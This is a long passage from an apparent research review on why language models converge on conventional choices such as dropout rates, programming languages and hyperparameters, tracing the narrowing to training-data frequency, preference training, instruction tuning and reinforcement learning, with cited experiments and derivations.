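Temperature had much less effect. Varying it between 0 and 1.5 had no clear effect on the variety of programming languages Qwen-2.5-Coder used. GPT-4o-mini's choices became slightly more varied at the top of that range, but probably in part because some answers failed. At 1.5, 65 per cent of its trading platforms used Python and 1 per cent used JavaScript, which suggests that about a third of the answers contained no usable code.

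The temperature test is also a reason to be careful with shares of 100 per cent. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder ran at its default temperature of 0.7 and used C++ all 100 times it wrote a library for parallel processing. In the temperature test, it used Python in 69 per cent of answers at a temperature of 0.5 and 56 per cent at 1.0. Since 0.7 lies between those temperatures, something else probably changed, perhaps the way the provider ran the model.

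Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents, which are newer tools, use a wider variety of libraries when working in existing projects.

### Hyperparameters in autonomous tuning runs

An agent that tunes a network makes many choices in a row and sees the result of each. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) describes good early guesses as a benefit of letting a language model propose the changes, and a tendency towards "conventional" configurations as a weakness. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) measured how widely such proposals range.

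The study used autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes the training program of a small language model. The researchers took 14 hyperparameters from the program, including learning rates and batch sizes, and set an allowed range for each. Each method had three runs of 24 hours of training time, and each trial lasted five minutes.

To measure variety, they rescaled each numerical setting's range to 0–1, calculated the standard deviation of the values tried, and averaged it over the settings. Values spread evenly over the range would score about 0.29.

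| Method | Spread of values | Trials that ran out of memory | Best result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.273 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| TPE | 0.196 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES | 0.158 | 16% | 0.9785 |
| Language model proposing settings | 0.035 | 1% | 0.9904 |
| LLAMBO, version following the original paper | 0.252 | 48% | 0.9862 |

CMA-ES is a classical search method that draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the better results. The language model in the fourth row was Qwen3.5-27B, which saw the earlier trials and proposed the next settings directly. For a hyperparameter that ranges from 0 to 0.5, a spread of 0.035 means a standard deviation of less than 0.02.

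All methods started from Karpathy's own settings, which scored about 0.991. The language model, which was prompted to be "creative but principled", improved on them only slightly after about 290 trials per run and did worse than random search. A much smaller model from the same family had almost the same spread, 0.037. One advantage of staying close to the starting point was that hardly any of the trials ran out of memory.

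The model may have stayed near Karpathy's settings because they were the best ones in the history it saw, so this result doesn't show that it preferred values common in public code. The experiment would need several different starting points to distinguish between these explanations.

LLAMBO used the same Qwen model and tried almost as wide a range of settings as random search. The language model predicts how well candidate settings will perform, and a separate rule picks which one to try. The narrowness therefore depended on both the model and the procedure around it. The wider search brought little benefit because nearly half of LLAMBO's trials ran out of memory.

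Ferreira and colleagues also let stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, edit the training program freely. That agent reached 0.9770, close to TPE, but the researchers did not measure the spread of its settings, so it is not known how narrowly a frontier model would choose hyperparameters in this setup.

Separate runs can also narrow in different directions. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent agents on one research task. The agents converged on five groups of similar solutions, which the paper calls "idea basins", and stayed there even though the system periodically condensed their conversation histories. The eight runs together covered more ground than any one of them, so someone who looked at a single run would underestimate the variety available from starting again.

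### Do models from different makers agree?

If models from different companies share the same defaults, asking a second model adds little variety. Twist and colleagues ranked libraries and languages by how often each of their eight models used them, then compared the rankings for each pair of models using Kendall's τ. This is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the benchmark tasks, the median τ was 0.53 for libraries and 0.54 for languages. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.54 means that two models put about 77 per cent of pairs of languages in the same order.

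For new projects, agreement between models varied by task. All eight models agreed completely on the main libraries for a web scraper. For a deep-learning project, three models each strongly favored a different library: GPT-4o-mini nearly always used TensorFlow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch and Mistral-7B always used Keras.

Requests for random numbers show a similar mixture. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* covers 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition. In 30 of them, the most common answer for the range 1 to 5 was 3, and in 28, the most common answer for 1 to 10 was 7. The models agreed less with 100 numbers to choose from. Although 42 led overall, 73 was the top answer in six combinations. An earlier study of six models had found that the favourites were 37, 47 and 73.

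*AlphaLab* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that different frontier models found different solutions in every field tested, and therefore recommends using several models on the same problem. But the comparison relied on single runs, and independent runs on the same task can also reach different solutions, so some of the differences between models may have been due to chance.

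## How to tell where the narrowing comes from

A model may prefer a dropout rate of 0.2 because that value was the most common one in the base model's training data, or because later training added the preference or strengthened a weak one. Developers use three main kinds of later training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Preference training makes it more likely to give the answers that raters prefer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards outputs that pass an automatic test, such as a program that returns the right result.

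Each source would leave a different pattern in copies of the model saved after each stage:

| Possible source | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | The base model gives 0.2 about as often as similar programs in its training data do, and later copies give it no more often |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The share of 0.2 moves towards its share in the example answers |
| Preference training | The share of 0.2 rises at this stage if it was already the leading value |
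| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | The leading value gains at this stage, even if other values work equally well |

This test needs a model whose developer has released both the training data and the saved copies. A researcher would count the dropout rates in the data, give every copy the same unfinished program ending in `Dropout(0.`, and compare each rate's share in the data and in each copy's completions. An unfinished program is a fairer prompt than a request, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Nobody appears to have run the test on dropout rates, but researchers have run parts of it on other choices.

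### Frequency in training data

Text prediction gives a base model a direct reason to copy frequencies. For each token, training penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a share f_i of otherwise identical passages continue with option i, the average penalty is

−Σ f_i log p_i

This is lowest when each p_i equals f_i. If 40 per cent of similar programs use 0.2, a well-trained base model should therefore give 0.2 about 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Frequency alone would produce a 90 per cent share only if 90 per cent of similar programs used 0.2.

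The comparison should use similar code, because the surrounding code affects the prediction. For example, 0.2 might make up 40 per cent of the dropout rates in all public code but 90 per cent of those in beginners' digit classifiers. A model that chose 0.2 for 90 per cent of such classifiers would then be predicting accurately, but would look too narrow compared with all public code.

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers count how often something appears in public collections. Redko and colleagues used The Stack, three terabytes of permissively licensed source code, to compare how common different languages for GPU programs are. TVM IR, the compiler language from their kernel tests, was rarer than CUDA. They also measured the token-by-token entropy of the models' output, which was higher for TVM IR with every model and operation they tested. This fits the models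 having seen less TVM IR in training, though some languages may just be harder to predict.

The models also did worse in the rarer language when they revised their kernels over five rounds. On the harder tasks with small inputs, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct kernels rose from 33 to 44 per cent in CUDA and fell from 65 to 35 per cent in TVM IR. But the tasks also differed in their starting point. For CUDA, the model translated a program from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, while for TVM IR it started from a working program in the same language. Redko and colleagues say that this difference and the unknown training data rule out a causal conclusion.

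Their count also covers languages, not settings, so it doesn't show whether 256 threads or tiles of 32 are the most common values in public kernels, as the frequency explanation requires. They didn't test base models either, so the repeated settings could come from any stage of training.

Twist and colleagues considered the same explanation for their models' heavy use of Python. They cite strong evidence that training code comes largely from GitHub. Python didn't have the most contributors there until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should contain a more balanced mix of languages. They infer that developers either favour Python when selecting training data or encourage it in later training.

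That is plausible, but the comparison has the same problem as a count of all dropout rates. Python may be far more common in solutions to short, self-contained exercises than on GitHub as a whole, and a base model would reflect that. The number of contributors is also a poor measure of how much code exists in a language.

Library choices fit the frequency explanation somewhat better, because older libraries have had longer to accumulate code. In the same study, the models used pandas, from 2010, in 58 per cent of computation tasks. They never used Polars, a similar library from 2020, although it was gaining GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) twice as fast. Models learn from the code that existed when their developers collected the data, which may not reflect the current interest that stars measure.

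Numbers also differ in frequency, and *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affects a model's choices. The prompts described situations with known odds, such as drawing a marble from a bag with 50 blue and 84 red ones. A calibrated model would give "blue" a probability of 50/134 and "red" 84/134. To estimate how often each number occurs in the undisclosed training data, the researchers looked up its frequency in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens.

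In the eight base models, errors on the marble problems increased with the difference in frequency between the two numbers, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. In many instruction-tuned models the correlation was negative, reaching −0.61 for GPT-4o mini. Frequency may not be the cause in either case. Small numbers are generally more common than large ones, so a big difference in frequency often means lopsided odds. Lopsided odds reduce the errors of a model that always picks the larger group and increase those of a model that spreads its probability evenly. The study also concerns the frequency of numbers in the prompt, not of numbers the model writes, so it provides little evidence about why a model would write 0.2.

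### Tracing repeated answers to training documents

The closest template for a dropout test is a study of fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of eleven recurring words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the 20,000 stories, and about half of the stories had a lighthouse.

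One of the four models belongs to OLMo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The researchers could therefore look for the words in the text that the model learned from, as well as in 2,700 contemporary novels. They separated fiction from other text, which is the equivalent of separating beginners' classifiers from other code. These are some of their counts per million words:

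| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's first training stage | Fiction in its later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The eleven words were more common in the later training data than in the other sources, but still far rarer than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contained any of them. A simple match between word frequencies in the data and the output therefore cannot explain the repetition.

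The words' share rose from 3.0 per cent of stories in the fine-tuning data to 8.0 per cent of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9 per cent of stories in the reinforcement-learning data. This makes the later stages a likely cause, but Hamilton and Mimno did not compare stories from OLMo's saved copies or train a model without the lighthouse stories. They suggest that training may steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they leave that idea to future work.

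For dropout, a researcher would count how often each rate appears in all public code, beginners' classifiers, example answers, and the preferred and rejected programs in the preference data, keeping a separate count for each. Suppose 0.2 made up 40 per cent of the rates in the classifiers and 45 per cent in the example answers, but 95 per cent in the final model's programs. The frequency of 0.2 in the data could not explain the difference. To find the cause, the researcher could replace 0.2 with 0.3 throughout the fine-tuning data, repeat the later training and see whether the model's most common choice changed.

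### How a preference for familiar text could narrow the answers

Preference training can favour common answers if the raters do. Typicality bias is the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derived how this bias would affect a model. They start with the reward for an answer:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

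x is the request and y is an answer. The term r_true(x, y) is the answer's true quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of the answer's familiarity. The weight α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the request.

RLHF looks for a new model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model:

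maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over requests and over the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is already known:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The bias now enters through r. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, and the noise term is the same for every answer and cancels, the result is

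π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Without typicality bias, α is zero and γ is 1, so equally good answers keep their original proportions. Typicality bias raises γ above 1, which gives the more common of these answers a larger share.

Suppose four dropout rates work equally well and have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent in the base model. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and the cubes of the shares are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing each by their total, 0.1, gives new shares of 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. The effective number of options falls from 3.6 to 2.4, although the raters had no reason to prefer any of the rates on quality.

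A better but less common rate could still win if its advantage were large enough. In the example, the rate at 10 per cent would need a quality advantage of β log 64 to become as likely as the leading rate, which is about 1.04 if β is 0.25. The Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one answer. Under that model, raters would have to choose the rarer rate about 74 per cent of the time on quality alone.

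Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they used the base model of Llama 3.1 405B to measure familiarity and 0.65 when they used that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

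Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, in which case α would partly measure clarity. The researchers also checked four other preference collections, where the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not hold correctness constant, and in one collection GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

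A further problem arises when the estimate goes into the formula. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. If raters respond to the average, then for answers that are all L tokens long the power becomes

γ = 1 + α / (βL)

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer but about 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Two long programs that differ only in their dropout rate would get almost the same reward for familiarity, so typicality bias may narrow short answers much more than it narrows one setting in a long program. The measurements of typicality bias concern written answers and do not settle whether this is true.

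The timing of the narrowing also suggests preference training is not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, write poems, and scored how much the poems varied in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training. The larger drop came before any preference training. Some of the base model's variety may have been of little use, as with the programs that didn't run in the study by Shypula and colleagues.

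### What instruction tuning changes

Some tasks, unlike writing poems, have a correct distribution of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as A with 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent. For each of five target distributions, they made 200 separate calls at temperature 1 and measured the total-variation distance between the answers and the target. They were mainly interested in simulated survey answers, so their results apply to code only by analogy.

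They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model family | Mean distance, base | Mean distance, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned model was worse on average in every family. Mistral's developers describe their model as fine-tuned on examples without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. Tuning did better on at least one individual target, the 70/30 choice, where the tuned Llama model had a distance of 0.02 and its base model 0.15.

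The base models also sampled poorly, and instruction tuning made this weakness worse. Jang and colleagues counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure, and all three base models failed both targets that had five options with unequal probabilities.

To see where the damage occurred, they tested OLMo-2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of its training:

| Stage | Mean distance from target |
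|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Fine-tuning added 0.085, preference training 0.090 and reinforcement learning 0.031. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so these increases don't measure the strength of each method by itself. Reinforcement learning might have added more if it had come first.

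More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so the researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder as a control. It starts from the Qwen2.5 base model and adds trillions of tokens of text prediction, without training to follow instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.540. Further text prediction evidently doesn't make a model worse at choosing with stated probabilities. The test did not include hyperparameters, so the coder model could still strongly prefer 0.2.

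The comparison between base and tuned models has one weakness. The base models got three worked examples in each prompt, while the tuned models got a plain request in their usual chat format. A final experiment removed this difference by changing only the weights. If θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θ_tuned for the tuned model's, the researchers built models with the weights

θ_base + λ (θ_tuned − θ_base)

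At λ = 0 this is the base model, at 1 it is the tuned model, and at 1.25 it goes a quarter further in the same direction. All versions got the same prompt with worked examples:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to fine-tuned | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

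Apart from a negligible dip for OLMo-2, the distance grew with the size of the update. This is the strongest evidence that the change in weights causes the narrowing. Format also seems to contribute, since the tuned Qwen model had a distance of 0.459 with the worked examples and 0.540 in its usual chat format.

Lovering and colleagues found a similar change in their marble problems and other tasks. Instruction tuning also had a benefit that the distances above don't show. It generally raised the share of probability on valid answers, which went from 54 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the marble problems. But average entropy fell by 0.50 bits on those problems and by 1.19 bits when the task was to pick a whole number from a range. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 per cent, when about 50 per cent would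 have been right.

Every test in this part gave the models the odds, whereas someone who asks for a classifier wants one good program. A model that returns the most likely option may be doing what fine-tuning rewarded, since example answers rarely involve a random choice. The results show that fine-tuning can turn a moderate preference into a near-certain answer, but they don't show how far it does so for dropout rates.

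### Why a higher temperature often cannot undo it

Temperature changes the odds between two tokens according to the difference between their scores, called logits. If the gap between the top two logits is g nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the top token is exp(g/T) times as likely as the second at temperature T.

Jang and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-4o. On the 70/30 choice it was 14.75 nats, so at temperature 1 the model was about 2.5 million times as likely to answer A as B. To get odds of 70 to 30, the temperature would have to satisfy

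T = 14.75 / log(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers. Even the smallest measured gap, 3.75 nats on a choice with three options, would need a temperature of about 7 to give the top two answers the right odds. These calculations include only the valid answers, and in practice the output would turn to nonsense before the odds were right.

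When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, the model switched from answering A every time to answering B every time, so it hadn't ignored the instruction. Stating the percentages also widened the gap, which was only 6.50 nats without them. The model apparently treated the request for a mixture as a request for the more likely option. The same models can often state the right distribution when asked to describe it, which is the idea behind verbalized sampling. In contrast, the researchers' eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including the plain request, all did badly on average.

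The gap for a dropout rate may be much smaller. In the example from the start, 2 had a probability of 90 per cent and 5 had 5 per cent, a gap of only 2.9 nats, so a temperature of 2 made a clear difference. The power of 3 in the typicality example is equally modest. For a one-token choice, it has the same effect as a temperature of one third, so sampling at temperature 3 would restore the original shares, though even that temperature is above OpenAI's limit.

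### When training rewards any working answer

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers tends to make the working solutions a model already produces most often even more common, although it gives all working solutions the same reward.

Suppose a model chooses one of several options, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct option and 0 for an incorrect one. If option i is correct and has probability p_i, and all the correct options together have probability S, then the average update raises its logit in proportion to

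p_i (1 − S)

If two correct options have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, S is 0.6 and their logits rise in proportion to 0.16 and 0.08. The leading option gets twice the increase, so its share of the correct answers grows, and the next update gives it an even larger share of the increase. The average update shrinks to zero as S approaches 1, because the reward is the same for every correct answer. The concentration comes from learning mostly from solutions the model already produces.

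A rare solution can also drop out of training entirely. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, a solution with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is under 2 per cent. D'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a solution becomes rarer, its chance of appearing and its average effect on training both approach zero, which makes the loss hard to reverse.

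The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, three training methods and five kinds of problem. The variety of correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so on as few as 22.

The researchers then changed the training to interrupt this process. They stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, however often each had appeared. This increased variety and success in models of three sizes. The extra practice on correct answers may account for some of the gain in success, but the recovery of variety fits their explanation well.

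Of the training experiments here, theirs come closest to programming, but their results concern distinct solutions, not numerical settings. If the automatic test checks only that a classifier runs, dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.35 earn the same reward, and the model should come to choose the more common one even more often. A test that measures accuracy on new data could reward a better rate, but only on tasks where the rate affects accuracy.

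### How frequency and tuning combine

There is good evidence that later training narrows choices for stated probabilities, poems and Python problems. The evidence that frequency in the training data narrows them is weaker. Text prediction does push a base model towards the proportions in its training data, and models do worse in a rarer programming language, although other differences could explain that result. It is plausible that the base model chooses 0.2 most often because tutorials use it so often, but nobody has shown this. Nor has anyone shown that the popular thread counts and tile sizes are the most common ones in the code that the models learned from.

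If both explanations are right, the most common choice in the training data would start as the favourite and tuning would enlarge its lead. The model's output could then be nearly uniform even if the training data were much less so. If four equally good dropout rates have base shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, raising each share to the power of 3 and rescaling gives the first 96 per cent, or about nineteen programs in twenty. With base shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the same calculation gives the first only 64 per cent, so small differences in public code could matter a great deal after tuning.

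The lighthouse stories fit this account less well, because the words that recur across them were rare in the first stage of training. Later training may have made them common. The random numbers that janus collected may include both patterns, because the tuned model shared the base model's slight preference for 42 but also favoured numbers that the base model did not. For dropout, the decisive comparison is between the base model and its fine-tuned copy. If 0.2 already leads in the base model, tuning has probably amplified a pattern in public code. If another rate leads there, the preference for 0.2 must come from later training, and counting values in public code would not have revealed it.

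## Deciding whether the conventional choice is a fault

Whatever its cause, a preference for 0.2 does harm only when another value would have served the user better. Three questions help to decide whether that is likely:

1. Does the task need one good answer, or a set of candidates to try?
2. Does the best value depend on the task?
3. Is it cheap to try a bad value?

Someone who wants one working digit classifier loses nothing if the model gives everyone else the same dropout rate. Someone who asks for twenty classifiers in order to train them all and keep the best loses a lot, because nineteen of them test the same rate. Suppose a fraction q of the settings in the allowed range are clearly better than the default. The chance that k settings drawn at random include at least one of them is

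1 − (1 − q)^k

If a random setting has a 5 per cent chance (q) of clearly improving on the default, the chance that at least one does so is 46 per cent with 12 random settings and 87 per cent with 40. Copies of the default have no chance. For a single answer, the default is the safer choice, because a random setting would fail to clearly improve on it 95 per cent of the time and might be much worse.

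The best value hardly depends on the task if performance is flat over a wide range, as it was for dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6 on the 2014 MNIST network. The best thread counts and tile sizes do depend on the task, since the popular values add almost no time on small inputs but up to 76 per cent on large ones. A setting's purpose can also show what its best value depends on. Dropout counters overfitting, so its best rate should depend on how much data there is, how large the network is and how often training repeats the same examples.

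Trying a bad value is cheap if the trial is short and the user can see the bad result and discard it. A trial is then worth running if

q × G > C

where G is the gain from a better setting and C is the cost of the trial in the same unit. A small digit classifier trains quickly, so even a slim chance of improvement justifies a few more runs. With a web framework, a team may discover the faults only after building on it for a year, and the cost of a bad choice then includes the rewriting. A model's preference for familiar libraries is arguably useful there, because many other programmers have already run into their bugs.

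### A default that was hard to beat

The best evidence for keeping a default comes from tabular data. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with four classical search methods on eight standard classification datasets, using five random seeds for each. All the methods chose from the same four kinds of classifier and the same hyperparameter ranges.

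For each seed, the researchers set aside 30 per cent of the data for a final test. They scored settings on the rest by three-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts and tests on each part after training on the other two. The search methods had access only to the cross-validation scores.

The language model, Claude Haiku, did not make the first guess. As in earlier systems of this type, the search began with a fixed default, which the researchers had chosen by hand. It was a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, with 100 trees of up to 16 levels each. The model then saw a description of the dataset and the results so far, and proposed one new configuration at a time. These are the best cross-validation accuracies, averaged over all datasets and seeds:

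| Trials | Fixed default | Language model, starting from the default | Random search | Optuna-TPE | Gaussian-process optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| 12 | 88.7% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| 40 | 88.7% | not run on all datasets | 90.0% | 90.1% | 89.9% |

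Gaussian-process optimization, a form of Bayesian optimization, estimates how well untried settings would do and how uncertain each estimate is, then tries a promising one. The fourth classical method, successive halving, is missing from the table because many of its trials use only part of the data.

The language model's apparent lead of 2 to 5 percentage points over the classical methods after one trial comes from the default, which the researchers tested before calling the model. Over the twelve trials, the model's own proposals added 0.40 points in cross-validation but made no improvement on the held-out data, where the difference was −0.01 points. A likely reason is that choosing the highest of twelve scores favours settings that happened to do well on those particular splits.

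Rodrigues and colleagues also started random search from the same default. The language model led by 0.20 points after two trials, had no lead after five and was 0.37 points behind after twelve. The researchers therefore recommend starting classical search from a sensible default and leaving out the language model.

On seven of the eight datasets, though, forty trials of classical search with Optuna-TPE gave a held-out accuracy only 0.20 points above the language model's, a gap that could easily be chance. Someone with one of those datasets could have accepted the default.

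The researchers chose this default, so the result doesn't show that a language model's unprompted choice would be equally good. They also didn't test deep neural networks, the case that matters for dropout, because training them repeatedly would have taken too much computing.

### The dataset where the default failed

On the eighth dataset, called vehicle, the default was a poor choice and the model stayed close to it:

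| Method | Held-out accuracy on vehicle |
|---|---|
| Fixed default | 73.5% |
| Language model, starting from the default | 73.3% |
| Successive halving | 79.3% |
| Gaussian-process optimization | 79.8% |
| Optuna-TPE | 81.4% |
| Random search | 82.4% |

Random search beat the model by about 9 points, with 40 trials to the model's 12. But when Rodrigues and colleagues extended the model's run to 40 trials, its best cross-validation score on this dataset stayed at 76.1 per cent. They describe the model as repeatedly proposing reasonable configurations close to those it already favoured. As in the tuning runs that Ferreira and colleagues studied, the model may instead have stayed near the best result in its history, which here was the default.

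Optuna-TPE beat the model by an average of 1.18 points across all eight datasets, with nearly all of that advantage coming from the vehicle dataset. A user can't tell from the default's score alone whether a dataset is like vehicle, because the default's 73.5 per cent there might have been the best score available. The user can find out by trying quite different settings, which takes little compute on small tabular datasets.

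Some other models did better than Haiku. When the researchers repeated the experiment with seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0 per cent on the vehicle dataset within twelve proposals, while the other five, including GPT-5-chat, stayed between 73 and 75 per cent. All seven tied on the remaining datasets. The recommendation to leave out the language model therefore rests mainly on Haiku's results, and a stronger model may search more widely. Because the methods differed on only one dataset, it's hard to know how often that would matter.

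### Narrower code can be better code

Repetition can also mean that a model has settled on a good algorithm. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines "generative monoculture" as output less varied than the human-written material a model probably learned from. Its programming experiment used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from early 2024, so its figures describe old models.

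The two models wrote Python solutions to 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. For each problem, the researchers compared at least 20 correct generated solutions with 20 correct human ones. The generated solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and resembled one another so closely that a plagiarism detector gave them very high scores. The human solutions scored zero on every problem.

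The narrower, generated code was more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission in the dataset. The correct generated solutions also ran faster, used less memory and tended to have lower time complexity, meaning their running time grew more slowly with input size. Wu and colleagues measured speed and memory by running the programs, but relied on GPT-3.5 to identify the algorithms and estimate the complexity.

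An easy contest problem needs one correct and fast program, and often has an obvious best method, so these results provide little evidence about tasks that need several candidates. They do show that comparing the models' variety with that of humans can mislead, because some of the variety the models lacked came from slower solutions.

Wu and colleagues also raise a risk that no individual user would notice. If programmers at many companies receive similar code, the same security flaw could appear in all their products. They did not measure this risk. It hardly applies to dropout rates, but it is a reason to care about variety in libraries or password-checking code, even when the usual choice suits each user.

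### When similar ideas fail together

A research agent that has a day to find the best solution needs several candidates. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents with more varied ideas do better in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They collected 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning tasks from competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

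The runs combined six language models with two scaffolds, the programs that manage an agent's attempts and decide which to develop further. Each agent first drafted up to five ideas. The researchers recorded which architecture each draft planned to train, such as a convolutional network or a set of decision trees, and calculated the entropy of these choices. The entropy measures variety in architectures, not in hyperparameters.

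Agents with higher entropy won more medals. The three strongest language models in the comparison, o3 and two versions of gpt-oss, used an average of 3.5 different architectures in their first five ideas. The three weaker ones, Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM, used 2.8. A more capable model might both propose more approaches and program them better, so this correlation alone doesn't show that variety leads to more medals.

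The scaffold also affected variety. When o3 ran in a scaffold called AIDE, two architectures made up 70 per cent of its first drafts. In another, AIRA-Greedy, it took four architectures to make up 68 per cent.

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompt. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the tasks with ten seeds each, in two scaffolds that normally encourage variety in three ways:

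- The agent sees its earlier drafts when it writes a new one.
- The prompt asks for a simple solution first and more complex ones later.
- The prompt tells the agent to vary its approach.

For the low-variety version, the researchers removed the instructions about complexity and variation, and told the agents to come up with ideas similar to those in their earlier drafts. This raised the share of tasks on which an agent's five drafts used at most two architectures from 40 to 70 per cent.

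| Scaffold | Change in share of attempts with a medal | Valid submissions, normal prompt | Valid submissions, low-variety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-Greedy | −6.9 points | 98% | 92% |
| AIRA-MCTS | −8.4 points | 98% | 90% |

About half of the loss in medals came from two tasks, converting written English and Russian text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying T5, a language model from Google, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try.

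In these two tasks, variety helped by making it less likely that the agent would fail to get any draft working. Five unrelated approaches that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing will all fail about 3 per cent of the time, but if all five drafts use one such approach and succeed or fail together, they will all fail half the time. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this protection to become less important as models improve at coding. They suggest that variety will then matter more for finding better solutions, which their experiment could not test well.

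Without those two tasks, the drop would be around four points, which is small for a comparison between two sets of 220 runs. The researchers also removed the request for increasingly complex solutions, which may have led the agents to attempt simpler ones, and they acknowledge that such side effects are hard to track. One prompt encouraged variety and the other asked for similarity, so neither shows how an agent behaves without such instructions. The experiment is good evidence that forcing an agent to repeat itself can hurt its performance, but ordinary mode collapse could do less harm.

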